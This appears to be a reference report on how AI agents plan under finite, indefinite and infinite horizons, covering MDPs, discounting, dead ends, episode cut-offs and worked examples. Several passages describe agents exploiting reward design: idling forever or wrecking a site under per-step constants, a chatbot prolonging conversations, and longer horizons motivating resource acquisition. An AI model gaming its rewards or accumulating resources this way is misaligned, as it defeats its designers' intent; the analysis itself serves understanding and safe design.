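# Planning under unbounded or indefinite time horizons and resources in AI agents

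## Horizons, rewards and resources

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out a course of action in advance. An AI agent is a program, sometimes attached to a machine, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to bring about particular results. Its designers must decide how far into the future those results count and how much time, computation, money and material the agent may use. Some tasks come with limits, since a chess game ends and a delivery robot has to return before its battery dies. Other tasks, such as keeping a power grid stable, have no set end. For these, designers either choose an artificial end or write down a goal that covers an endless future, and in theoretical work they very often leave out resources as well.

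Much of the mathematics comes from operations research, control theory and economics, where it goes back to the 1950s. AI researchers took it up widely in the 1990s, and it is now the standard framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. AI safety researchers are also interested in it because a longer time horizon can make it worthwhile for an agent to gather equipment, money or influence before starting its task.

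### A decision problem with two states

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an MDP as having a set of states (descriptions of the situation at one moment), a set of actions, the probability that each action moves the system from one state to another, and a reward (a number scoring what happens at each step). The Markov assumption is that the present state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the next one. Designers can usually make this true by putting more information into the state, but doing so increases the number of states.

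*12.5 Decision Processes*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* on artint.info, gives a small example. Each weekend Sam is healthy or sick, and either parties or relaxes. When healthy, Sam gets a reward of 10 for partying and 7 for relaxing, and stays healthy until the next weekend with probability 0.7 after partying and 0.95 after relaxing. When sick, Sam gets 2 for partying and 0 for relaxing, and recovers by the next weekend with probability 0.1 after partying and 0.5 after relaxing.

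A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Sam has four policies that ignore the date: always party, always relax, and the two that party in one state and relax in the other. The return is the total that the agent tries to maximize, calculated from the rewards of all the steps that count. Since chance makes the return vary, theorists compare policies by value. The value of a state under a policy is the average return for an agent that starts there and follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

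Suppose that only a fixed number of weekends count, and that Sam simply adds up the rewards. The way to solve this is to start at the end. On the last weekend nothing follows, so Sam takes the larger immediate reward, which means a party in either state, worth 10 or 2. With two weekends left, a sick Sam who relaxes gets 0 now and then has even odds of a weekend worth 10 or one worth 2, which makes 6. Partying gives 2 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8, so relaxing is better. Carrying the same calculation back one weekend at a time, and always assuming the best choice afterwards, gives these totals:

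| Weekends left | Healthy, relax | Healthy, party | Sick, relax | Sick, party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 24.02 | 24.12 | 11.8 | 9.16 |
| 4 | 30.50 | 30.42 | 17.96 | 15.03 |

A sick Sam should rest on every weekend except the last. The healthy case is closer, and it flips. Partying wins with three weekends left or fewer; relaxing wins with four, by less than a tenth of a point, and goes on winning at every longer horizon. Sam's tastes and constitution are the same in every row of the table, so the number of weekends alone accounts for the change. artint.info draws the general lesson that a problem with a fixed end may need a policy that depends on the time as well as the state, whereas an infinite-horizon problem whose rules never change has an optimal policy that ignores the clock. (The textbook's own solution, which uses a discount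 factor of 0.8 to give later weekends less weight, has Sam party whenever healthy.)

When the agent cannot see the full state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the policy must choose actions based on past observations and actions, or on the probability of each possible state given that history.

### How tasks end

With a finite horizon, the number of steps is known beforehand. artint.info's *1.5 Agent Design Space* gives the example of a doctor who has time for one test before treating a patient, and so plans for two stages. Its example of an indefinite horizon is an agent travelling to a location. The trip will end, but the number of steps depends on what happens on the way, and the agent does not plan beyond its arrival. In an MDP, the modeller represents arrival as a stopping state that the agent cannot leave and where it receives no further reward. Boutilier and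 colleagues point out that rewriting such a problem as a finite-horizon one requires first finding a limit on the number of steps needed to reach the goal.

An infinite horizon means that the model has no end. The textbook's example is the module that keeps a legged robot upright. The robot will eventually stop walking, but the modeller doesn't want any particular final step to influence the present one. This is useful because an agent with an end date behaves differently as the date approaches, as Sam's last weekend shows, and if the designer picked the date arbitrarily, the change in behaviour is arbitrary too. However, simply adding up the rewards no longer works, because a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 100 at every step both sum to infinity.

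The remaining case is the unknown horizon, where an end date may already exist but the agent does not know it. For example, a tenant decides whether to plant fruit trees without knowing when the landlord will sell the house. The literature does not always separate this from the indefinite case, and artint.info's definition of "indefinite" (the agent will stop but does not know when) covers both. The difference matters for planning because the traveller has a model of what ends the trip and can act to end it sooner, while the tenant may have no such model, and perhaps no sensible probabilities for the date.

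### Four meanings of "horizon"

The horizons discussed so far are all objective horizons, meaning stretches of future time whose rewards count in the agent's goal. The word "horizon" has at least three other uses, and arguments about long-horizon AI easily go wrong when its meaning changes partway through.

Lookahead is the number of steps a planner computes before it acts. A chess program whose goal is to win an eighty-move game may look only ten moves ahead and estimate how good the position is at that point. The textbook's term for an agent that looks a single step ahead is "greedy or myopic". Short lookahead limits the calculation but doesn't change the goal, so lengthening the lookahead of a program with a distant goal makes it better at pursuing that goal.

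Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent in episodes, which begin from a reset and stop when the task finishes or after a set number of steps. A developer training a robot may cut episodes off at 1,000 steps because longer ones cost too much, while intending the robot to work for years. Whether the trained robot then behaves as though nothing after step 1,000 matters depends on how the developer scored the cut-off and on what the robot learned.

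The fourth use has become the best known, and it differs from the others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes "time horizons" for leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators estimate how long each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, takes a skilled human. They then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures to find the task length at which it would succeed half the time. For a GPT-5 agent, that length was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a time horizon of that length does not mean a 50% chance of success on each such task.

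METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week, with a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In May, METR had warned that its tasks then could not support measurements above 16 hours. The new set includes much longer tasks.

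METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, whatever its exact value. METR says it is not the length of time a model can run unattended, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't measure how far into the future a model's goals extend. A model could complete a week's programming with a goal that covers nothing beyond the last test passing, and an incompetent agent could have a goal that gives full weight to results a century away.

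### What planning costs and what acting costs

An agent consumes computation when it plans, and money, energy, tools and material when it acts. Simple models often ignore both kinds of consumption, but in different ways and with different consequences.

The calculation for Sam took a few lines because there were two states. Boutilier and colleagues use an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory, and describe its world with six features: location, with five possible values; tidiness, with five degrees; and four yes-or-no facts. These give 400 states, and ten more yes-or-no facts would give 409,600. The textbook's older version of the same material, artint.info's *9 Planning with Uncertainty*, nonetheless classifies the MDP under "offline" and "perfect rationality". Offline means that the agent reasons before it acts, and perfect rationality means that it picks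 the best action however much reasoning that takes. Artint.info's *Dimensions of Complexity* lists "bounded rationality" as the designer's other option. For a broad class of POMDPs without a fixed end, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a good enough policy exists, so more computation does not always help.

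A modeller can include the costs of acting in an MDP by subtracting a cost for each action from the reward. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, an office robot waits for a letter and delivers it for a total reward of 20, which falls to 16 when every action except staying put costs 1. Classical AI planning, an older tradition in which a plan either reaches the goal or fails, typically left out such costs, and the survey describes its implicit assumption as "achieve the goal at all costs". Including action costs does not by itself limit the resources an agent uses, because a large enough expected reward can outweigh any cost. The modeller has to add a budget separately, for instance by including the remaining money or battery charge in the state.

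Theorists ignore limits on computation mainly to separate the question of what the best policy is from the question of how to find it. The best policy is a standard for judging any practical program, even if no computer could ever reach it. The practice is also partly historical. Boutilier and colleagues remark that in operations research and decision analysis, a human analyst would often build a small model by hand and leave out whatever seemed irrelevant, so the number of states was less of a worry than it is in AI, where the program is supposed to work without such help. Theorists ignore limits on money and material mostly for convenience. If supplies are plentiful relative to the task, modeling a limit that is never reached only adds states. Ignoring the limit is reasonable for a robot carrying coffee across an office, but much less so for an agent whose goal has no end date, because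 almost any supply becomes scarce over a long enough run.

Neither sort of resource is currently close to free. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily use of AI agents in October at $2,400 and the 90th-percentile researcher's at $23,000, at the company's list prices for outside customers.

### The building example

A decision problem simpler than Sam's, because it involves no chance, shows how horizon and resources interact. An agent can either earn 1 unit of reward per step from the start, or spend 100 steps building equipment, earning nothing, and then earn 2 units per step for as long as the task lasts.

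Suppose a task lasts T steps, with T at least 100. An agent that works throughout earns T, while one that spends the first 100 steps building earns 2(T − 100). The two earn the same when T is 200, and building first earns more on any longer task. At 150 steps, working throughout earns 150 and building first earns 100. At 1,000 steps, working throughout earns 1,000 and building first earns 1,800.

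The agent should either start building immediately or never build. Partly built equipment earns nothing, so abandoning it wastes the steps already spent. Working for a while before building is worse than building at once, because each step of delay earns 1 unit but loses 2 at the end. Once the agent has started, it has no reason to stop. With j building steps and n total steps left, continuing to build is better than going back to work if n > 2j. If this held at the start, it holds at every later step, because each building step reduces n by 1 and 2j by 2.

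The different horizons can lead to different choices here too. Suppose a planner looks 150 steps ahead in a 1,000-step task and has no estimate of what lies beyond. It expects 150 units from working and 100 from building, so it works. It makes the same choice at every step and finishes with 1,000 units where 1,800 were available, although its goal covered the whole period. Training in episodes of 150 steps could also produce this behaviour, because building yields less than working within any single episode.

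The figure of 200 also depends on the materials being free. If they cost c units, building wins only when T exceeds 200 + c, so a cost of 50 units raises the threshold to 250 steps. More generally, if building takes B steps and raises earnings from 1 to m units a step, the threshold without material costs is mB/(m − 1). For equipment that takes 100 steps to build and raises earnings by a tenth, the threshold is 1,100 steps. For any improvement, however small, and any finite build time and material cost, building first is the better policy beyond some finite horizon.

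## Tasks that end at a time nobody fixed

In the building example so far, the task has lasted a set number of steps. Suppose instead that the agent must produce 1,000 units, stops as soon as it has them, and wants to take as few steps as possible. Working from the start takes 1,000 steps. Building first takes 600, with 100 to build and 500 to produce the units, so it is the better plan. The horizon is now indefinite, because when the task ends depends on the agent's plan.

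### Reaching a goal at the lowest cost

Theorists call this a stochastic shortest-path problem. "Stochastic" means that chance may affect where an action leads. The problem is an MDP in which each action has a cost and the process stops at an absorbing goal state, like the traveller's arrival. A policy is "proper" if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every starting state.

*Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) gives a test, from the control theorists Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis, for whether a policy is certain to reach the goal eventually. A policy is proper if, for some number of steps m, the agent has a positive chance of reaching the goal within m steps from every starting state. Let ρ be the smallest of those chances. The probability that the agent has not reached the goal after km steps is at most (1 − ρ)^k, which shrinks towards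 zero as k grows, and the expected number of steps is at most m/ρ. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the agent needs at most 50 steps on average, although a single run could take far longer. The expected total cost is therefore finite without discounting.

The standard theory assumes that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state. Hansen repeats an example from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis in which the agent can finish at a cost of 2 or stay at a cost of 1. Staying costs less at each step, but the total cost of always staying is infinite, so finishing is optimal. (With a discount factor below one half, staying forever would cost less than 2.) If staying were free, never finishing would cost nothing and the second assumption would fail. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022)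 points out that a minimum cost above zero for every action prevents this, and *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) describes adding a tiny cost when a problem has free actions.

Under these assumptions, some optimal policy is proper and ignores the clock, so an agent following it has no equivalent of Sam's last weekend.

### When the goal may be out of reach

In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) object that the first assumption excludes too many real tasks. A Mars rover can get stuck, and an indoor robot can fall down the stairs. They define a dead end as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes these from states that are dead ends only under a particular policy, from which a different policy could still reach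 the goal.

If the agent can avoid dead ends from its known starting state, little changes, since it needs a proper policy only from that state. But if every policy risks reaching a dead end and costs continue there, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so the agent can't choose between them by comparing expected costs.

One remedy is to penalize failure. Kolobov and colleagues show that applying a penalty D only on arrival at a dead end can make a state that might still reach the goal cost more than a dead end. Suppose D = 100 and a state's only action costs 1.01 and leads to the goal 1% of the time and to a dead end otherwise. The state's expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, while the dead end's is 100. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state and take the penalty D, which caps the cost of every state at D. Because giving up always ends the run,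 the problem becomes an ordinary shortest-path problem again, and the usual algorithms solve it.

The agent's best choice depends on the size of the penalty D. Suppose that building the equipment has a 10% chance of destroying the site on the last building step. Working by hand still takes 1,000 steps. Building takes 100 steps, followed by 500 more with probability 0.9 or the penalty D with probability 0.1, for an expected total of 550 + 0.1D. The agent should give up at once if D is below about 611, build if D is between 611 and 4,500, and work by hand if D is above 4,500.

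The other remedy is to maximise the probability of success first and to minimise cost only among the policies that tie for the highest probability. Kolobov and colleagues suggest it for cases such as climbing Everest, where the climbers may treat death as infinitely costly. In the building example, it means working by hand however small the risk of an accident. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) proposes the same ordering and shows that minimising cost alone can go wrong even when costs stay finite. In the paper's example, one policy reaches the goal 95% of the time at an expected cost of 1.1. Another starts with an action that has a cost of −1 and leads to a dead end 95% of the time. Since the dead end costs nothing, the second policy's expected cost is −0.9, and an agent that only minimises expected cost chooses it even though it reaches the goal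 just 5% of the time.

Both 2012 papers average costs only over runs that reach the goal, so the comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a newer criterion that also counts that cost, up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable.

For any one problem, a large enough penalty D gives the same optimal policies as putting success first. On 21 benchmark problems, Kolobov and colleagues found that a penalty of 500 always gave a policy that was optimal under both criteria, and that solving the version with the penalty was at least ten times faster. But they chose 500 by inspecting the problems and had no general method for choosing a penalty. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proves that no single penalty works for every problem. The building example shows why, since the penalty at which the agent switches to working by hand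 rises from 4,500 to 40,500 if the risk of an accident falls from 10% to 1%.

Freire and Delgado also think that putting success first is often unreasonable, because an agent following that rule would accept a cost of 1,000 instead of 1 to raise its chance of success from 89% to 90%. Their alternative gives each run a utility that falls as its cost rises but stays within fixed limits, plus a bonus K for reaching the goal. If K is larger than the distance between the limits, every successful run scores higher than every failed one, but a policy with a much lower cost can still be preferred despite a slightly lower chance of success. When the limits are 1 apart, a K above 89 guarantees that the 90% policy is preferred at any cost, while a lower K can favor the lower-cost policy. This flexibility makes planning harder. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* notes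 that the optimal policies are non-Markovian, meaning that the best action depends on the cost already accumulated as well as the agent's present state.

This mathematics doesn't determine how bad failure is. Missing a concert, another example from Kolobov and colleagues, costs about as much as the ticket, so a finite penalty suits it well. For a fatal accident, the designer has to decide whether any finite penalty is acceptable.

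### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same constant c to every reward does not change how policies rank when all runs have the same length, because over T steps it adds cT to every policy's total. In the original building example, both plans last T steps, so they still break even at 200 steps, whatever c is.

When the agent can affect how long a run lasts, adding a constant to the reward for every step can reverse the ranking of its options. Suppose that filling the quota of 1,000 units takes 600 steps and earns a bonus of 500 at the end. The agent can also idle, or wreck the site, which takes one step and ends the run without a bonus. The totals below add a constant reward of 0, +1 or −1 for every step before the run ends.

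| Reward per step | Fill the quota | Wreck the site | Idle for 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 1,100 | 1 | 2,000, and rising |
| −1 | −100 | −1 | −2,000, and falling |

With no constant, the agent fills the quota. At +1 a step, it does better by never finishing, because after 1,100 steps the total reward from idling exceeds the total from filling the quota and keeps growing. At −1 a step, wrecking the site is best because it stops the losses soonest. The designer may have meant the −1 to make the agent hurry, but this works only if the bonus exceeds 599 or wrecking the site carries a large enough penalty. If every run lasted 2,000 steps and the constant continued after the quota was filled or the site was wrecked, each total would shift by the same amount and filling the quota would still be best.

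This causes trouble when a program learns the reward from people's choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines a common method in which people compare two short stretches of behaviour of equal length. The method assumes that people are more likely to choose the stretch with the higher total reward. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals equally, so no number of comparisons can reveal it. Yet in a grid world where each step towards a goal has a reward of −1, changing that to +1 makes the optimal policy avoid the goal. The paper reports that without a correction, the method performed catastrophically in such tasks, on both human and artificial preferences.

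*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one correction, which is to continue each finished run with steps that earn exactly 0. This gives the learned rewards a fixed point of comparison. Developers have also commonly forced all tasks to one length, and Knox and colleagues suspect this problem is part of the reason. A fixed length suits a simulated robot better than a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses a chatbot as its example of a task with a variable length, since both the chatbot's decisions and the user's replies affect how long the exchange lasts. A chatbot that received a constant reward per turn would therefore earn more by prolonging the exchange.

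### Training limits that look like endings

Cutting training episodes short exposes the agent to more varied situations, but it also adds endings that aren't part of the task. Many learning algorithms score an action by adding its reward to the estimated value of the next state, which is called bootstrapping. When the task really ends, nothing follows, so the algorithm correctly adds zero. Adding zero at a cut-off is a mistake because the task would have continued.

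The effect of this mistake depends on the sign of the rewards. If the agent normally receives a positive reward at each step, states near the cut-off look worse than they are. If each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds no bonus, a run that the developer stops at step 200 has the same total reward as one that reaches the goal at step 200, so a failed run can be mistaken for a successful one.

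In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues proposed different treatments for two kinds of time limit. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as part of its state. If the limit exists only for training, the algorithm should add the estimated value of the last state at the cut-off, as though the run had continued.

Their simplest demonstration used a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, staying put had no penalty, and episodes lasted at most three steps from a random starting cell. A standard agent, which treated the cut-off as an ending and was not told how many steps remained, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. An agent that was told how many steps remained went to the nearest goal if it could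 reach it and otherwise stayed put, which is optimal for a three-step task. The agent that estimated the rewards it could still earn after the cut-off always went for the more rewarding goal, which is optimal if the task has no limit.

Sometimes an agent cannot do well without knowing the time. In another task, jumping earns a reward of 1 but leads to a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that does not know which step is the last can do no better than never jumping.

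Pardo and colleagues then tested PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks. Giving the agent the remaining time as an input significantly improved its performance and stability. The advantage was clearest without discounting, where standard PPO often became unstable. In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the agent with this input learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. The undiscounted agent without it learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright, much like the agent that idles for +1 a step.

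The dive would be a bad habit for a robot that has to keep going, so the researchers used the second remedy for such tasks. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, the hopping robot kept going for at least a million steps, or about two hours. With the same remedy, another agent learned to push a cube to a series of targets, a task with no natural ending. It trained for 50 steps at a time, and in 1,000-step tests it reached far more targets than standard PPO did. These results come from simulations and a few algorithms, and Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that agents without either remedy often perform fairly well, for instance when time limits are so long that episodes rarely reach them.

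The benefit of estimating value past the cut-off also depends on how accurate the estimates are. In the original building example, with 150-step episodes, the estimates would let the agent credit finished equipment with earnings beyond step 150, correcting the bias against building. If episodes lasted 80 steps and always started with nothing built, the agent would never see finished equipment and could not learn what it was worth. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states, which here would mean beginning some episodes with the equipment partly or fully built.

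Cut-offs can also interfere with reward shaping, a technique that adds small rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster. In the standard form, each state has a "potential", and the extra rewards depend on the change in potential from one state to the next. Over a full run they cancel out, leaving the optimal policy unchanged. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that when an episode is truncated, a term for the last state's potential remains. The agent can then gain by being in a high-potential state at the cut-off, even if it would never have reached the goal.

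In 2018, the environments in OpenAI's Gym library reported a time limit as an ending by default, and Pardo and colleagues had to remove that feature for their second remedy. Gym's successor, Gymnasium, returns separate signals for a real ending ("terminated") and a cut-off ("truncated"), but the learning algorithm still has to treat the two differently. Developers of language models face a similar choice when an answer reaches its maximum length. They can score the answer as a failure, which makes the limit part of the task and rewards brevity, or leave it out of training, which gives the model no direct reason to finish in time.

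## Discounting and the effective horizon

The most common way to keep the return finite in a task that never ends is to give each reward less weight the later it arrives. The designer chooses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent's return becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. Theorists call this geometric discounting because each weight is γ times the one before. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the return is at most R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, earning 1 per step forever is worth 100 and earning 100 per step forever is worth 10,000, so the agent can now tell the two apart.

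Discounting also lets a planner calculate values without working backward from a last step. The planner starts with any guess at each state's value and repeatedly applies the Bellman update. For each action, the update adds the immediate reward to γ times the average value of the next state. The highest of these totals becomes the state's new value.

Suppose two planners start with guesses of the state values that differ by at most 10 in any state. Both use the same immediate rewards, and neither averaging over next states nor taking the best action can widen the gap. Multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the guesses differ by at most 10γ after one update and 10γ^k after k updates. The update leaves the true values unchanged, so every guess converges to them. Convergence is slower when γ is close to 1. Guaranteeing that an error shrinks to a tenth of its size takes 11 updates at γ = 0.8, 230 at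 0.99 and 2,302 at 0.999.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

Discounting gives every future reward some weight, however distant. The effective horizon roughly measures the delay at which the weights become small. One common definition is 1/(1 − γ), the sum of all the weights. Another is the half-weight point, ln 2 / ln(1/γ), the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one.

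| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Half-weight point | Delay at which weight falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 13.5 steps | 90 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 458 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 4,603 steps |

Rewards still matter after either number of steps. A reward 1/(1 − γ) steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate reward, and if an agent earns the same reward at every step, about 37% of its discounted return comes from beyond that point.

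A discounted task with an effective horizon of 31 steps can also differ a good deal from a task that lasts 31 steps. Without discounting, a healthy Sam should relax rather than party if at least four weekends remain. If the weekends never end and Sam discounts them, relaxing is better only when γ exceeds 30/31 (about 0.968), where the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 31 weekends. Relaxing gives up 3 points now for better health later, and that health is worth only about 3.2 points even without discounting, so a small discount is enough to make partying the better choice.

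A planner can ignore rewards beyond some depth if their total weight is small enough. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it must look 458 steps ahead to leave out only 1% of the weight. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" differently, for a measure of how deep a search must go in undiscounted tasks with a fixed end. This report calls that depth "lookahead".

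### What the discount factor stands for

A designer may discount because early results are worth more, as with money that can earn interest. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, accept that discounting may suit unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but object to it in robotics, where the planner minimizes physical quantities such as time and energy. A unit of charge used at step 500 drains a robot's battery as much as one used at step 1.

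The discount factor can also represent a chance that the run ends. If the run stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, the agent reaches the kth step ahead with probability γ^k, and the expected undiscounted total reward equals the discounted return. An agent can discount for both reasons. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), an agent with discount factor γ follows a first policy until a random time that arrives with probability p at each step, which gives a combined factor of (1 − p)γ. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the combined factor is 0.9801, and the effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor), falls from 100 steps to about 50.

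This interpretation assumes that the chance of ending is the same at every step, however long the run has lasted and whatever the agent does. That may be false. It is false for the Mars rover that can get stuck, because its risk depends on where it drives. An agent that uses γ = 0.99 only to keep the sums finite will plan as though it had a 1% chance of stopping at every step, even if nothing threatens to stop it.

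Both interpretations keep the agent's plans time-consistent. The relative weight of two future steps stays the same as they approach, so the agent has no reason to change its plan just because time has passed. Other ways of discounting do not guarantee this.

### Planning with an unreliable model

Developers also lower γ to limit the effect of errors in the agent's model of its world. An agent that learns this model from limited data will make mistakes, and those mistakes have more chances to affect a long plan. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the goal, from the guidance discount factor, which the planner uses in its calculations. They show that a lower guidance factor can produce a better policy even when the policy is judged using the higher evaluation factor.

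Their explanation is overfitting, which means choosing an answer that suits the accidents of a small sample. Suppose the planner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and consider the set of policies that would be optimal under at least one possible assignment of those probabilities. At γ = 0, the set contains only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). The set never shrinks as γ rises. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, it contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is high enough, unless the maximum reward is available in every state. With more candidates, a planner using a flawed model is more likely to choose a bad policy.

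Jiang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first bounds the loss from planning with a guidance factor γ below the evaluation factor γₑ. It equals R(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) and falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second bounds the loss from model error. It grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and with the number of candidate policies, and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The total is usually lowest at an intermediate guidance factor, and this factor increases with more data.

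They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with an evaluation factor of 0.99. The planner learned each problem from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten random actions. The best guidance factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it was still well below 0.99 with 50 runs. When the planner had a correct model but could simulate only a limited number of runs, the best search depth likewise increased with that number.

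Later work mostly supports this. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also found that intermediate values worked best, and that the best value rose as the model improved. *POMRL* (2022) found that better prior knowledge of the transitions lengthens the best planning horizon, as more data does. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the argument about candidate policies to programs that infer a reward from someone's behaviour. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) studies the trade-off for agents that cannot see the full state.

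Lowering the discount factor γ can also help agents that learn values directly by bootstrapping. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove that for several such algorithms, lowering γ is equivalent to keeping the original γ and penalizing large value estimates, once the rewards and learning rate are rescaled. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.05 times the square of each estimate. States that the agent rarely visits receive little of this penalty, so the researchers expected a lower γ to help less when data was collected unevenly, and they found this in grid-world tests. A lower γ also helped less when the agent moved quickly through all parts of the grid. In simulated robot tasks with up to 200,000 steps of experience, a lower γ generally helped more when there was less data, although the results varied widely between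 tasks.

*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) connects this use of γ with the chance that the episode ends. Lowering the factor from γ to (1 − ε)γ gives the same optimal policy as keeping γ but assuming that each action sends the agent to a random state with probability ε. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to an ε of about 9%. The planner acts as though any step could disrupt its plan, which is sensible if the model is poor.

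### The discounted building example

If the task in the building example never ends, working from the start is worth 1/(1 − γ). Building first earns nothing for 100 steps and then 2 units a step, which is worth 2γ^100/(1 − γ). Building is better when 2γ^100 exceeds 1, that is, when γ exceeds about 0.9931.

At γ = 0.99, working is worth 100 and building about 73. At γ = 0.999, working is worth 1,000 and building about 1,810. Amit and colleagues describe 0.99 as common practice in simulated control tasks. An agent using that value would never build, although without discounting, building yields more than working in any task longer than 200 steps. After a million steps the agent would have earned a million units, whereas building first would have earned 1,999,800.

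The threshold is equivalent to about a 0.69% chance of ending at each step. At that rate, the agent has a 50% chance of surviving the 100 steps of building, so doubling its earnings exactly makes up for the risk. The average run lasts about 145 steps, less than the 200 needed with a fixed end. Building still breaks even because the equipment keeps earning in the runs that last much longer than average.

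If building takes B steps and multiplies earnings by m, it is worthwhile when γ > m^(−1/B). Equipment that takes 100 steps to build and raises earnings by a tenth requires a γ above about 0.99905, which means a chance of ending below 0.095% per step. Costs also raise the threshold. If the equipment in the original example needs 50 units of materials at the start, γ must exceed about 0.9952.

### When discounting changes the goal

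An agent that refuses to build loses some output. In tasks with a goal, discounting can make the agent avoid the goal altogether. Georgiev and colleagues give an example with positions 0 to 5 on a line. The agent starts at 0, the goal is at 5, and each action moves it one position left or right, except that moving left at 0 leaves it there. An action at position x costs x + 1, and costs stop at the goal. Without discounting, walking straight to the goal is better, because it costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 in total, while staying at 0 costs 1 a step forever.

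With discounting, staying costs 1/(1 − γ) and walking costs 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. At γ = 0.9 these come to 10 and about 11.4, so the optimal policy is to push against the wall forever. This happens whenever γ is below about 0.916. A higher γ fixes this, but how high it must be depends on the task. If the line had ten moves costing 1 to 10, the threshold would rise to about 0.979, and a γ of 0.95, which works on the short line, would fail.

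Georgiev and colleagues accept that a careful choice of γ can avoid this, but they consider discounting a heuristic. They prefer to minimise the real cost and let the agent stop at the goal. That seems right when the goal is reachable and the costs are physical, but it helps less when the task has no goal to stop at.

Raising γ can change an agent's choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.276 and 0.724. At low γ, the agent goes left because it gives the 50 little weight. At intermediate γ, it goes right because it gives the 50 much more weight than the loss that follows. At high γ, it goes left again because the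 loss nearly cancels the gain. A developer who tested only γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 would see the same choice twice and could wrongly conclude that γ made no difference.

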